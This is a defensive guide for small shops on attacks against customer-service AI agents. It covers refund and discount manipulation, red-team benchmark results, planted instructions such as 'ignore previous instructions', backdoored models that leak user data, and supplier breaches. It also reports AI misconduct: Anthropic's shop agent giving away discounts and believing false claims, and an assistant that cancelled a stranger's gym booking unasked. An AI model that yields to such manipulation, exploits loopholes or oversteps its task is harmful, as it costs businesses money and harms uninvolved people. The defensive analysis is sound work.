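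Even if the agent can leak only one record per conversation, planted text can affect more than one conversation. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a product review that the agent reads while helping 30 different customers a day. If the agent can send data to the attacker, it could leak each of those customers' records. Leaking all 40,000 records at that rate would take more than three and a half years, so the shop would have time to notice. An agent with an administrator key could leak them all in the first conversation.

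The rule works only if the customer's number comes from the shop's login system. If the model supplies the number, planted text can get it to supply a different one. The developer also has to protect every table with private data, including orders and support messages, because a rule on the customer table doesn't protect an address stored in an order.

Staff need a different rule, because an employee who asks the agent to summarise today's open tickets has to see more than one customer's messages. The database could still limit that task to the 40 open tickets. The agent should never use the administrator key for this, even if doing so makes the set-up easier.

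A shop that rents its whole system from a vendor usually can't write these rules itself. The owner can ask the vendor whether the agent looks up data with the customer's own access or with a key for the whole shop. The owner can also check this with two test accounts, by logging in as one and asking the agent for the other's order. If the agent refuses, the model may only be following an instruction, which planted text could override, so the tool's log should also show that the order system returned nothing.

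## Tampering with orders, refunds and payments

Someone who wants an undeserved refund from the example shop only needs the agent to make one false entry in the order system, and the payment provider then sends the money. They don't have to get any data out of the shop, so blocking unknown web addresses doesn't prevent this. Row-level security doesn't help either if the order really belongs to the person asking.

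Each step can also look like normal work. The agent reads an email about a broken lamp, looks up the order, issues a refund and replies, and its log shows the same steps whether or not the lamp was broken. Unlike copying customer records, changing them can also destroy information. A false delivery address replaces the true one, so the shop needs a history of earlier values to restore it.

### Four abuses in the shop

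| Abuse | Text that starts it | Permission it uses | When the shop notices | Can the shop reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | Customer email or web chat | Issue refunds | When someone compares refunds with returned goods, if anyone does | Rarely, once the money has reached the customer |
| Changed delivery address | Email saying that a customer has moved | Change delivery addresses | Days later, when the real customer asks about the parcel | Yes before dispatch, sometimes until delivery |
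| Unauthorised discount | Web chat, often a long one | Send email or issue refunds | When someone looks at the order's price or its refunds | Often before dispatch, though the customer may object |
| Altered supplier bank details | Invoice or email in a supplier's name | Edit supplier details | Often weeks later, when the supplier asks for its money | The record can go back, but the payments seldom do |

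A customer can get an undeserved refund by lying about a fact or by persuading the agent to break a rule. A human employee might also believe a false claim that a parcel arrived empty, and shops have always absorbed some of these losses. An agent that refunds a purchase after 90 days, when the shop accepts returns for only 30, has broken a rule that ordinary software could have enforced by checking the order date.

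An outsider can divert a parcel if the shop hasn't sent it yet and the agent changes the delivery address without checking who is asking. The shop then loses the goods and probably owes the real customer a replacement. An automatic message to the customer's existing email address would often reveal the change within hours, before the parcel is sent.

The shop's agent has no discount tool, but it can still promise a discount in an email from the shop's address or refund $80 of a $100 order, which amounts to an 80% discount. An owner reading through the six permissions could easily miss this.

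The owner of a small British firm wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked the website's chatbot into 25% off, bargained it up to 80% and ordered £8,000 of goods, according to the news site dev.ua. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, adds that this reportedly took an hour and that the chatbot produced a coupon code, although it had no authority to give discounts. The owner cancelled the order and the customer threatened to sue, but the incident doesn't settle whether a firm must honour its agent's promises. The only source for the story is the owner's post. A shop can set its checkout to accept only codes that the owner created, but that doesn't stop an agent from promising a discount in writing.

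### Invoice fraud with and without an agent

Invoice fraud is older than AI agents. A criminal writes to a firm in a supplier's name, sometimes from the supplier's own hacked mailbox, and gives new bank details. The firm loses money only if an employee believes the message and changes the supplier's record.

In the example shop, the agent changes the record. When the owner pays the next bill, the screen shows a familiar supplier, an expected invoice and the usual amount. The only sign of fraud is in an email that no person at the shop has read.

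Criminals can also hide instructions in an invoice, which work on an agent but not on a bookkeeper. But an agent can check the account number on every invoice against the one on record, even when a bookkeeper would be too busy. This only requires reading the supplier's details, so the shop doesn't have to let the agent edit them.

The loss grows until somebody complains. If the shop pays a supplier $3,000 a week and the supplier asks about missing payments after four weeks, $12,000 has gone to the criminal. The bank may be able to recall the last payment, but criminals usually transfer the money elsewhere quickly.

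The standard defence is to phone the supplier on a number the shop already has before changing the bank account. An agent that can edit supplier details, including phone numbers, may weaken this defence, because an attacker could get it to change the number first and the bank account a week later. The owner's call would then reach the criminal, so a number from an old paper invoice is safer.

### A shop run by Claude

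An attacker needs only one successful deception to change bank details, whereas attempts to get refunds and discounts often involve a customer who keeps pushing. The low success rates of planted instructions against the newest models don't show how well an agent resists that pressure, because handling refund requests is part of its job.

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-checkout shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, talked it into offering many discount codes. It let other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for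 the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the shop's agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius got better tools, including one that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a second agent as its manager. The shop did much better with honest customers and rarely lost money in a week. After the manager was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half.

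However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of them gave up the whole price instead of part of it. The manager agent refused more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks explains why they shared many weaknesses. A small firm that has one agent approve another's refunds could have the same problem.

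Fixed procedures worked better, such as making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. One employee said a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager, and after more persuasion Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

These customers were AI specialists who enjoyed causing trouble, so an ordinary shop should expect fewer attempts. Several changes were made at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

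### Tests with dishonest customers

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) measured how often agents break a written policy. One AI system played the agent, with tools and a company policy to follow. Others read the same policy, planned a deception and played customers asking for things it forbade. For example, to cancel a non-cancellable ticket, the customer might falsely claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning the type of ticket.

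The researchers ran each of the 20 airline tasks four times. GPT-4o carried out the forbidden action in 70% of runs with the scheming customer and in 42.5% with one who simply asked. In 85% of the tasks, the attack succeeded in at least one of the four runs. Reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each reply reduced the attack's success rate on a single attempt, but across the five models tested, the rate of at least one success in four attempts still exceeded 80%.

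The team's 30 retail tasks tested a simpler rule, that the agent must verify a customer's identity before acting. GPT-4o broke it in only 2.5% of runs. The identity rule requires one definite step, while the airline rules require the agent to doubt what a customer says and check it, so this result doesn't mean that shops are safer than airlines.

GPT-4o is an old model, and few real customers have read a company's internal policy. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested 100 scripted messages on GPT-4o and four newer models across ten areas of customer service, and airline support was again the easiest to exploit. The models had no tools and Zhang scored only their first reply, so no money could move even in the simulation. The results apply mainly to unauthorised discounts, where a written promise alone can cause trouble.

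The most useful test for a shop is *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), which simulates a retailer with 33 tools and a policy that explicitly forbids whatever the dishonest customer wants. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer without seeing the policy. It had a plausible story and a list of tactics to try after each refusal, such as claiming urgency, saying that another agent had already approved the request, or demanding a manager. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, without the approval that the policy requires.

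These are the failure rates for four of the six models tested:

| Model | Customer with no prepared strategy | Persistent customer with a story | The same, with fixed checks on tool calls | Persistent customer after a genuine first request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 27% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 29% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 31% | 66% |

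These rates include failures other than stolen refunds. After running out of tactics, the simulated customer asks for something the policy does allow, if there is such an option, and the agent also fails if it doesn't deliver that. An agent that became suspicious and refused a legitimate refund would count as a failure, though the shop would lose a customer's goodwill rather than money. The 153 tasks behind the middle columns are 17 scenarios repeated with different names and order details, so they are less varied than 153 separate scenarios would be.

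The last column, which should worry a shop most, shows tests in which the customer began with an honest request, such as naming a registered person to collect an order. Once the agent had done that, the customer made an unrelated, forbidden request, such as sending a gift card balance to a new email address. Failures rose for every model, which Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute to trust built up earlier in the conversation. To check whether length alone could explain the rise, they tested two models in conversations of similar length without the honest request, and the failure rate was lower (40% against 57%). Sending the policy again just before the dishonest request made no difference.

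A shop could start a new conversation for each request, so that the model's input no longer includes earlier politeness. That seems worth trying, but the experiment didn't test it.

The fixed checks in the table are ordinary software that compares each tool call with the policy and the database before allowing it. They cut failures by about 8 percentage points on average across the six models. A second AI model that read the whole conversation and judged each call cut them by 9 points. However, the fixed checks also improved every model's combined score for refusing dishonest customers and serving honest ones, while the AI checker lowered that score for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixed checks can miss a violation that is visible only in the conversation. With either defence, the average failure rate was still about 30%.

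All the models in the table now have successors, but a shop that bought its agent earlier in 2026 and hasn't changed it may well be running a model of the same generation as those tested. The studies differ too much in their tasks and definitions of failure to show how fast models are improving.

### When the customer sends an agent

An AI model played the customer in that experiment, and real customers are beginning to send their own agents. In September 2026, a coalition of banks warned that agents that buy things for people could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

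The most obvious change for the shop is that customers can persist with little effort. The British customer reportedly spent an hour bargaining with a chatbot, which most people wouldn't do for a $30 refund. An agent could do it overnight for every order its owner has ever placed. Some agents would refuse to lie, and TACT-Bench had to discard runs in which the simulated customer refused to play its role. But a customer who asks only for "the best refund you can get" may not notice whether the agent lied.

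An agent can also mislead another without disputing any facts. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) reports an experiment on messages between agents in which mentioning a limited earlier agreement raised the share of unauthorised requests by the receiving agent from 43.3% to 96.7%. The receiving agents still reached decisions that fitted the evidence, and their permissions hadn't changed. In the shop, a supplier's agent might cite a small price change the owner once accepted as consent to a much larger one. The shop's software should look up what the owner agreed to instead of relying on the other side's description.

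Businesses can also manipulate customers' agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Some businesses' descriptions contained false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or instructions to the customers' agents. These instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest business when the customers' agents used GPT-4o or one of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

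Every model also strongly preferred the first offer it received. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and Bansal and colleagues reported that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to make an offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. These are 2025 models, and the example shop's agent doesn't choose suppliers. If the owner ever lets it do so, a dishonest supplier might win orders by replying fastest, without planting any instructions.

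### The gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew who had asked his AI assistant to book a popular gym class. He was using OpenClaw, open-source agent software, with Claude as its model. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives this sequence, based on the ABC's report:

1. The assistant found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.
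2. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether it could move him to the top.
3. It replied that it had already cancelled the place of the person in first position while testing the system, so he was now third.
4. He told it to undo the cancellation, and it couldn't.

The booking system checked that people were acting for themselves when they booked or joined a waiting list, but not when they cancelled. The assistant could therefore remove a stranger from a waiting list but could not put them back, and that person would have had to rejoin at the end.

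Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the cancellation after Andrew's request to move up. The order affects how much he is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could do, which is a fair point if the request came first. Andrew did not ask the assistant to remove anyone in either version. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted.

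Andrew's assistant exploited a flaw in somebody else's system and took a place from another customer. Nobody intended any harm, so this was not an attack in the everyday sense, but a deliberate queue-jumper could have sent exactly the same cancellation request. The case also differs from accidents such as the deletion of the PocketOS database, in which an agent damaged its own user's company with a token that the company had stored.

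A small firm should therefore plan for such cases as if they were attacks. The same check on cancellations would have stopped both Andrew's assistant and a deliberate cheat, so the gym didn't need to know which one it was dealing with. Intent matters more afterwards, when the firm decides whether to ban the customer or call the police. Deterrence is also limited, because a warning about prosecution won't influence customers who don't know what their agents are doing.

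Something similar could happen in the example shop if a customer tells her agent to get a sold-out lamp by Friday. Her agent might ask the shop's agent to refund someone else's order for that lamp, which would put it back in stock. To prevent this, the order system has to check that an order belongs to the person asking before it makes any kind of change, including a cancellation or refund. The shop also needs its own way to restore an order, because the software that made a wrong change may be unable to reverse it.

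### What a refund limit does

Checking that an order belongs to a customer doesn't stop that customer from lying about it, and no model refuses every dishonest request. A cap on refunds limits the loss, whatever caused the mistake.

Suppose the shop's agent may issue refunds of up to $200 each and can process 30 an hour. If nobody is watching for ten hours overnight, the most it can pay out is

$200 × 30 × 10 = $60,000.

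A limit on each refund sounds cautious but leaves the total almost open. Here is what different limits would do over the same ten hours:

| Limits | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| $200 per refund, 30 an hour | $60,000 |
| $50 per refund, 30 an hour | $15,000 |
| $200 per refund, 5 an hour | $10,000 |
| $200 per refund, 30 an hour, $500 a day in total | $500 |

Stealing the $60,000 would take 300 refunds, or two days' worth of orders. If the software allows only one refund per order and pays only to the card the customer used, an outsider would need 300 orders of their own to collect all of it. With fewer orders, most of the money would go to other customers, some of whom would give it back. Allowing refunds to gift cards or new accounts removes that protection.

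If the daily limit resets at midnight, the agent could pay out $1,000 between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., with $500 before midnight and $500 after. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period keeps the maximum at $500. A fraud that nobody notices for a month could still cost $15,000, so somebody has to check the list of refunds each morning. This takes a few minutes when the refunds can't total more than $500.

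The daily limit can delay refunds to honest customers. If 4% of the shop's 150 daily orders lead to a refund averaging $50, the shop refunds six orders a day for a total of $300, well below the limit. If a faulty batch of lamps doubles the number to twelve, the agent can pay the first ten, and the last two customers have to wait for a person to approve theirs. An attacker can cause the same delay on purpose, because two refunds of $200 and one of $100 use up the whole day's allowance. A smaller limit per customer makes this attack harder.

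The refund tool or the payment provider, not the model, has to enforce the daily limit. The limit should also cover store credits, gift cards and partial refunds. In Anthropic's shop, discounts fell while refunds and credits rose, so a limit on discounts alone would not have covered the increase. If the agent's product has no setting for a daily limit, the owner may be able to switch off the agent's refund permission at night. Customers would then have to wait until morning for refunds, but the shop would lose nothing to refunds overnight.

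One false change to a supplier's bank details can redirect every later payment, so a daily total doesn't work as a safeguard. The agent can pass on a supplier's request, but the owner should make the change.

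## Attacks through suppliers and connectors

The example shop's owner can limit refunds and keep the agent away from suppliers' bank details, but runs almost none of the software that makes up the agent. The vendor runs it, usually on rented computers and often with another company's model. An attacker who breaks into one of these companies may be able to read the shop's records without sending the shop a message.

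### Who holds the keys and sees the data

The vendor's software handles a customer's email by sending the text to a model. The company that runs the model, called the inference provider, may be the model's developer or a separate company that hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some vendors use an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many inference providers.

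| Party | What it can see | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Every message and every result from a tool | Tokens for the mailbox and order system, logs, the agent's memory |
| Vendor's cloud host and code store | Usually little in daily work | The vendor's servers and code, sometimes with keys in them |
| Connector's developer or operator | Whatever passes through the connector, if it runs on their servers | Sometimes a token of its own |
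| Aggregator, if there is one | The full text of requests and replies | Possibly logs |
| Inference provider | The full text of requests and replies | Possibly logs |
| Mailbox and order system providers | The records themselves | The list of valid tokens, and the power to cancel them |

The owner chose the first and last of these and may never have heard of the others. Users of Notion, a notes and documents app, were in that position in November 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a break-in at Fireworks AI, an inference provider, exposed some of Notion's AI chats.

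### The Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies connect to their other systems to keep track of conversations with customers. According to The Record, the sales software company Salesloft bought it in 2024. Many of these companies linked Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of clients, deals and support requests, and Drift stored the tokens for those links.

The attacker first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies keep their code, and had access from March to June 2025. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found that the attacker had downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated tasks. The attacker also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, then entered Drift's cloud account at Amazon Web Services and took the customers' tokens. The findings quoted in Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* don't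 explain how the attacker got into the GitHub account. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft attributes the breach to this account, not to a weakness in Drift.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker has access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses Drift's tokens to copy customers' Salesforce records |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a few Google accounts linked to Drift |
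| 19 August | Salesloft issues its first alert |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens, and the attacks stop |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token connected to Drift may be in the attacker's hands |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores its link with Salesloft |

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the attacker's database queries. The attacker first counted each customer's accounts, deals, users and support cases, then copied them. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. Four queries of that size would cover all 40,000 customer records in the example shop.

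The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's researchers think these credentials were the main goal. In late August, CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reported that Mandiant's investigators had not yet seen anyone use them.

Google told CyberScoop that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected by the theft, according to The Hacker News (2025). These figures are compatible, because many firms never announce a theft and 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers. *Hackers breached Salesloft’s GitHub in March*, published by Security Affairs, names Zscaler, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks among the victims. All three sell security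 products, so better staff could hardly have protected a small firm.

The attacker had valid tokens, so they didn't have to deceive a model or trick anyone at the affected firms into clicking a bad link or giving away a password. The damage to each firm still depended partly on how much it had let Drift read and whether it had left passwords in support cases.

### How long a stolen token works

Many services issue an access token and a refresh token when an owner connects an agent. The access token may expire after about an hour, and the agent's software then uses the refresh token to get a new access token without asking the owner. A refresh token can last for months.

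A short lifetime for access tokens helps if a thief copies only an access token from a log file. It helps much less if the thief also has the refresh token, and Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds of token. Even a one-hour lifetime may be too long when a thief can copy everything with four queries.

Restricting which internet addresses a token can be used from can help more. The addresses in Google's report include exits from Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A system that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would have rejected requests from those addresses. Few small firms can set this up themselves, but an owner can ask whether the order system supports it.

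The owner should revoke the token in the mailbox or shop platform, because the system that issued it has to cancel it. Deleting the agent, ending the subscription or changing the mailbox password may leave the token valid. Revoking the token ends the access but doesn't recover data already taken.

Some products use an API key instead of an OAuth token. An OAuth token is issued when someone clicks "connect", while an API key is a long-lived key that the customer creates and pastes into the product. Salesloft said it would deal with the OAuth tokens, but it told customers who had linked other applications to Drift with API keys to replace those keys themselves, The Hacker News reported.

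Customers also had reason not to wait for a complete list of affected connections. Salesloft first said that the theft affected only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce. Google issued a wider warning eight days after the tokens for that link were revoked, so a customer who relied on Salesloft's statement could have left a stolen email token active for those eight days.

### Connectors that change after installation

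In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a malicious connector called postmark-mcp. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a legitimate email service that had no involvement with the connector. Fifteen versions worked normally, but the next one secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to an address that the connector's developer controlled.

A connector like this needs permission to send email, and the same permission covers adding a recipient, so the owner has nothing new to approve when the connector is updated. The model calls the connector to send a message to one customer, and the connector then adds the second address without the model's involvement. The agent's log of tool calls would look normal, but the email service's record of sent messages would show the extra recipient.

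An owner could keep using a version that somebody has checked, but would then miss security fixes. If a connector runs on its operator's servers, the operator can change it without the shop installing an update. The simplest protection for a small firm is to use few connectors and to prefer those made by the company whose service they connect to.

Add-ons need checking even when they come from a marketplace, because some are malicious. In February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Nearly all of those belonged to one campaign, so the rate is weak evidence of how common malicious add-ons are on other marketplaces.

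Altered software can also steal keys for AI services. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes packages on npm, a public library of program code, that steal credentials and spread into the software the developer builds next. Criminals can use stolen AI keys in "transfer stations", services that pass large numbers of other people's requests to AI models. In some cases, attackers used an accidentally exposed key within minutes, and the owner's bill reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped it. A shop that pays for its own model access, rather than having its vendor pay, would owe such a bill and should set a spending limit with the provider.

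### Models with a hidden backdoor

An attacker can alter the model itself. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, tested what could happen if someone modified an open-weight model and offered it online as an assistant for a particular profession. They modified three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Each model had tools to look up stored information about its user and make web requests.

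The trigger was one to five ordinary words from the user's field. When a question contained these words, the model was supposed to look up the user's details and send them to an outside server in a request that looked like a search. For each combination they tested, Zhang and Pei tried 1,000 questions with the trigger and 5,000 general ones, using invented user data in an isolated environment.

The backdoor worked on 94.3% to 98.8% of the questions that contained the trigger. On a general test of conversation quality, the modified models scored less than 1% below the originals, so a buyer comparing test scores would have had no reason to suspect them.

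Testing the model would probably not reveal the backdoor either. With two-word triggers, it went off by accident on at most 0.3% of general questions, so an owner who asked 100 such questions would have at most about a 26% chance of setting it off. The owner would also have to examine the tool calls to notice, because the model could still answer the question helpfully.

Zhang and Pei built the backdoored models themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many are in circulation. The attack also needs an agent that can both read private information and contact any server. Zhang and Pei point out that strict limits on outgoing connections reduce the exposure, just as those limits do for planted text. A shop whose vendor uses a model directly from a major developer faces little risk from models modified by strangers. The risk is greater if the vendor, or a relative helping the owner, chose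 a specialised model from a public site because it was free.

### Providers that expose what users type

An inference provider can leak a shop's data even if its model is sound. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports the results of a search for such leaks by the security company Dragos. From July to November, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including AWS keys to empty accounts. If somebody used one of these "canaries", the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

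Attackers stole prompts from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) dates the earliest break-in to mid-July. In the largest break-in, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tested some of the planted keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add their own users. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly also copied the real customers' requests that the providers were handling at the time.

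Many of the stolen or exposed prompts were sent with zero data retention, a setting under which the provider doesn't routinely store a request after answering it. This can reduce what a thief finds in old logs, but the provider still has to read each request to answer it, so the setting doesn't help, as Moore wrote, when the attacker is already inside.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. The anoni.net community's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the incident, describes a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request and can keep a copy. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web links from more than half of the prompts sent to its model. The developer MiniMax later acknowledged that its security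 monitoring had recorded links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has switched this off for the routes it identified and says it found no other disclosure of prompts or replies to third parties.

The study doesn't show how likely a particular shop's provider is to leak, and Dragos didn't name the three providers. The real number could be higher, because a thief who copied a prompt without using the bait would have gone unnoticed. The AWS keys would also have attracted criminals who want computing accounts and may have little use for customer messages, such as a complaint about a parcel.

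Other disclosures that month support the general finding. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder used a flaw in open-source software for running models to obtain the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) told customers that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that the leak happened because an AI coding agent published a credential in the company's public code. The credential gave access to a private collection of prompts the company kept for testing.

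The aggregator OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the entry points for particular models, in some cases as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and notified customers who might be affected. Those customers include software companies, so a shop using their agents would learn of the problem only if the vendor passed the message on. OpenRouter also notes that some affected providers have published nothing.

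### Is a large supplier safer?

A shop with 12 staff would struggle to run an agent more securely by itself, because nobody would install an urgent update at night or notice a strange login. The suppliers in the Drift case could at least end the Salesforce thefts from hundreds of firms by revoking the tokens together. Dragos considers it safest to send AI requests directly to the company that runs the model, although it also saw a large American provider open links again after a request. Running a model in-house avoids that exposure, but the cheapest complete machine in Dragos's examples costs $6,950. Dragos thinks most teams should run models in-house only for their most sensitive work.

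A shared supplier is a more attractive target than a single small business. Google analyst Tyler McLellan told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attackers seemed to take whatever they could reach. A small shop's records can therefore be stolen along with those of the supplier's other customers, even by a criminal who would never target the shop itself.

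Suppose a supplier has 700 customers and a 5% chance each year of a theft that affects all of them. That averages 35 victims a year, but all 700 would be hit at once, about once every twenty years. If each customer instead ran its own agent, with a 10% yearly chance of a theft, there would be an average of 70 victims a year. An insurer or a government might reasonably fear the shared supplier more, but a single shop would still be better off with it because the shop's own risk would be half as large.

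These rates are invented, and nobody has good figures for either side. Months passed after the first break-in at Salesloft before the tokens were revoked, so a supplier that reports no break-ins may just not have found one yet. But the shop's realistic alternative is an agent that nobody watches, so an established supplier is probably the better choice for most small firms.

The number of suppliers also matters. If each of five suppliers has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. An owner can't do much to reduce each supplier's risk, but may be able to drop two of the five.

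### What a small customer can find out, demand or switch off

The owner can start by checking the lists of connected apps in the mailbox, shop platform and accounting software. These lists usually show each app's permissions, and sometimes when the app last used them. The owner should remove any app that nobody recognises or uses.

The lists don't show which companies the vendor itself relies on. European data protection law gives the shop some help here, because a vendor that processes customers' personal data needs the shop's authorisation to pass the work to other companies. Many vendors publish a list of these "subprocessors". The owner can also ask:

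- Which company runs the model, and do requests ever go through an aggregator or reseller?
- How long do the vendor and the inference provider keep prompts and replies?
- Can the product work with read-only access, or with access to fewer records?
- Who checks the connectors before an update?
- How quickly will the vendor tell customers about a theft, including one at its own suppliers?

A shop paying a small monthly fee can rarely negotiate with its vendor. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, end users may lack the bargaining power and technical information to check suppliers further up the chain. But the owner can compare vendors before buying, and a vendor that can't say who runs its model is a poor choice for handling 40,000 people's records.

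If a supplier reports a break-in, the owner can follow much the same steps that Google recommended to Drift's customers:

1. Revoke the supplier's access in every connected system, including those the supplier believes are safe.
2. Replace any API keys that someone at the shop created for the product.
3. Search the tickets, emails and notes that the agent could read for passwords and keys, and change every one.
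4. Check the logs of the connected systems for unusual logins and large exports, going back to the earliest date the supplier gives.
5. Reconnect only after the supplier has explained the cause, and with fewer permissions if possible.

The first step takes minutes if the owner knows where the settings are. It is worth practising on a quiet morning, when the staff can also check whether they can answer customers for a day without the agent.

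## How likely an attack is and who bears the loss

To decide how much work to put into closing off routes into the business, the example shop's owner needs some idea of how likely an attack is and how much of the loss the shop would have to pay. News reports often merge three separate questions: how often attackers try, how often they harm a firm, and how often the harmed firm is small.

For attacks that reach the agent, the expected loss in a year is roughly

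*a* × *s* × *d*,

where *a* is the number of attacks, *s* is the share that succeed and *d* is the average damage. Benchmarks give some idea of *s*, and the agent's permissions limit *d*. The least certain of the three is *a*.

### Planted instructions on the open web

Researchers can search public web pages for planted text, but not private inboxes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive for almost 4,000 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches, because many pages only quote these phrases to explain them. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

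Most of these weren't attempts to rob anyone. The websites' own operators had placed about 80% of them. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387, which Khodayari and colleagues sorted by purpose:

| Purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
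| No clear purpose beyond replacing the AI's task | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Of the 13 meant to steal data, nine were meant to extract the system prompt and four to extract other secrets. Another 157, counted in the first row, contained commands such as deleting a database table. Both kinds were rare, but they were mainly aimed at customer support agents like the example shop's.

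Google searched several versions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't say how many there were, so the increase could have been small in absolute terms. Most of what it found was pranks and attempts to influence search results or keep AI away. It saw few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google still expects more attacks and more effective ones, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and criminals are automating their work.

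Two security companies published examples from their own monitoring. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* gives percentages but no totals. Of the planted instructions, 28.6% tried to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. The last group included a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 called this the first reported case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use.

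*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, describes ten live websites and names no victims. One site had instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. It is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two lists together would count it twice. Another site had instructions to hand over a secret API key, which Sewani classed as theft. But the same text included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking competitions, so the page may have been part of a puzzle.

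Sewani also thinks that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, but website owners copying a joke or an anti-crawler notice from each other would produce the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

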